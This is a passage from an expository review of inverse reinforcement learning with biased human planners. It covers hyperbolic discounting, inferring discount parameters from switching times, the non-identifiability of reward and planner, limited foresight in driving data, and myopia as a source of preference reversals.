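which comes from an uncertain hazard rate, as in Sozou's argument. The estimated risk of the task ending is a/(b + t), which falls the longer the task continues. They require a > 1, because total value can otherwise be infinite.

The method first needs a forward solver, which finds the best behaviour for given values of a and b. The value function V(x, t) depends on the state x and the time t, and must satisfy a continuous-time Bellman equation. In this equation, V multiplied by the risk of ending equals the best available sum of the current reward and the expected rate of change of V. A neural network represents V. The program repeatedly picks random states and times, measures the network's error in satisfying the equation there, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared error. The best action at any time then follows from V.

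The program infers a and b from the moments at which a person switches from one action to another. The old action is better just before a switch and the new one is better just afterwards, so the two must have equal value at the switch. The program searches for the a and b that make the differences between the two actions' values at the switches as small as possible. This search also requires the derivatives of V with respect to a and b, so the program trains a second network to satisfy the equation for those derivatives.

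In a simplified version of one of their tasks, a person continually decides whether to spend their income, which is worth 1 per unit now, or invest it at a fixed interest rate i until the task ends. At time t the expected time remaining is (b + t)/(a − 1), so switching from spending to investing becomes worthwhile when i(b + t)/(a − 1) exceeds 1.

| Discount function | Switch at i = 0.1 | Switch at i = 0.05 |
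|---|---|---|
| a = 2, b = 5 | t = 5 | t = 15 |
| a = 3, b = 15 | t = 5 | t = 25 |

A single switch at t = 5 fits both discount functions, so we need a second interest rate to tell them apart. The full task provides this variation because its interest rate fluctuates. The other task is to move a point along a line towards either a small reward nearby or a large one further away. Schultheis and colleagues did not test the method on people. In both tasks, they simulated the decisions and added noise to the switching times. The mismatch was smallest near the true parameters, and the gradients mostly pointed towards them.

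The paper calls it preference reversal when its agents switch from spending to investing, or from the small reward to the large one. But like the earlier agent that updated its belief about the hazard rate, these agents are time-consistent and planned to switch from the start. In the simplified task, a naive agent that restarted its discounting at every moment would face the same problem each time, so it would never switch. The method therefore recovers a person's beliefs about a changing risk. Using it to measure time inconsistency would require a different forward solver.

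### Learning the bias from data

All these methods specify in advance how the person might be biased. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to avoid this by representing the person's planning with a neural network learned from demonstrations. Learning the planner could give better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias, but replacing an exact planner with an approximate network reduced accuracy by more than this gain. They concluded that such systems would still need some built-in knowledge of human biases for the foreseeable future.

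If we know a person's bias, their behaviour can reveal more about the reward than an optimal person's would, as Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan argued in *Irrationality can help reward inference* (2019). In the gym example, an agent that does not discount will buy a membership and exercise if the benefits are worth more than 17, so if we see it exercise, we learn only that they exceed 17. If a naive hyperbolic agent buys a membership and then goes home, we learn that the benefits are worth between 27 and 32.

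The advantage disappears if the observer assumes the wrong bias. An observer who assumed the agent was noisy but did not discount would have to treat either the purchase or the decision to go home as a mistake, and might conclude that the benefits are below 17. Chan and colleagues later found that treating a systematic bias as noise can be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping one's initial guess.

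Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann raised a more basic objection in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). An agent's behaviour depends on both its reward function and how it plans, but we observe only the behaviour. Alice's visits to the donut shop fit a naive planner that values the cafe more, a perfect planner that values the donuts more, or a planner that hates donuts and always does the opposite of what it wants. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help, because some absurd combinations of reward function and planner are about as simple as any that fit.

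Skalse and Abate found ambiguity even when assuming that we know how the agent plans, so Armstrong and Mindermann's objection adds to it. Evans and colleagues limit the ambiguity by allowing only three types of agent, none of which systematically chooses what it likes least. This restriction is reasonable, but the agent's choices cannot justify it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need some assumptions about what people value that do not come from observing their behaviour.

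### Short foresight in human data

People may also depart from optimal plans because they do not look far enough ahead. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, tested this idea on recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Their model learns one reward function and several policies. Each policy adds up the rewards over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate for later rewards. Another network sets each policy's weight in each situation.

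They compared it with a standard IRL method that plans over the full horizon. The table shows how often each model's most probable action matched the person's action in episodes the models had not seen.

| Model | Road crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Foresight mixture fixed within an episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Foresight varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
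| Direct imitation, no reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Modelling foresight as limited and varying with the situation clearly improves prediction. But direct imitation, which infers no preferences, predicts best, so we cannot judge whether an inferred reward is right by accuracy alone. The standard and new methods also inferred similar reward functions, with average correlations of about 0.75 for the crossing task and 0.86 for the highway task. In these tasks, the assumption about planning changed the predicted behaviour more than it changed the inferred preferences.

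Kim and colleagues also looked for links between foresight and personality. In the crossing task, people whose foresight varied less between situations reported more anxiety, but the link was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for task scores. On the highway, more impulsive people changed their foresight more when another car was close, but that measure reproduced poorly when the researchers retrained the model.

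The study does not test for hyperbolic discounting, because all its policies discount exponentially with γ = 0.99. Its tasks also did not have people make a plan and then let them reconsider it, which a direct test of time inconsistency would need.

### Reversals without a self-control problem

Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson showed in *Myopia and Discounting* (2017) that poor foresight can also produce hyperbolic choices. Their agent is perfectly patient but can only estimate how good a future event will be. Each estimate is correct on average, with a random error whose variance is n times the delay t. Before making the estimate, the agent expects such events to have an average value of zero, with variance v. By Bayes' rule, it should multiply the estimate by

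v/(v + nt) = 1/(1 + (n/v)t).

This is a hyperbolic discount function with k = n/v. The agent discounts distant rewards because it knows little about them, and it reverses its preferences as the rewards come closer and its estimates improve.

Such an agent does not want to commit itself, because its later selves have the same goals and better information. It would turn down a free contract that forced it to exercise, and would not take Beth's detour to avoid the donut shop. Gabaix and Laibson also predict that people discount less when they are better at forecasting, have more relevant experience or take more time to think.

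Alice may have the same values whether poor foresight or present bias explains her choice, but she would need different help in each case. If she is bad at predicting how she will feel after each meal, better predictions should change her choice. If she is present-biased, she may already know how she will feel and benefit more from a route that avoids the shop. Willingness to pay for such a route would be evidence of present bias, though unwillingness would not rule it out.
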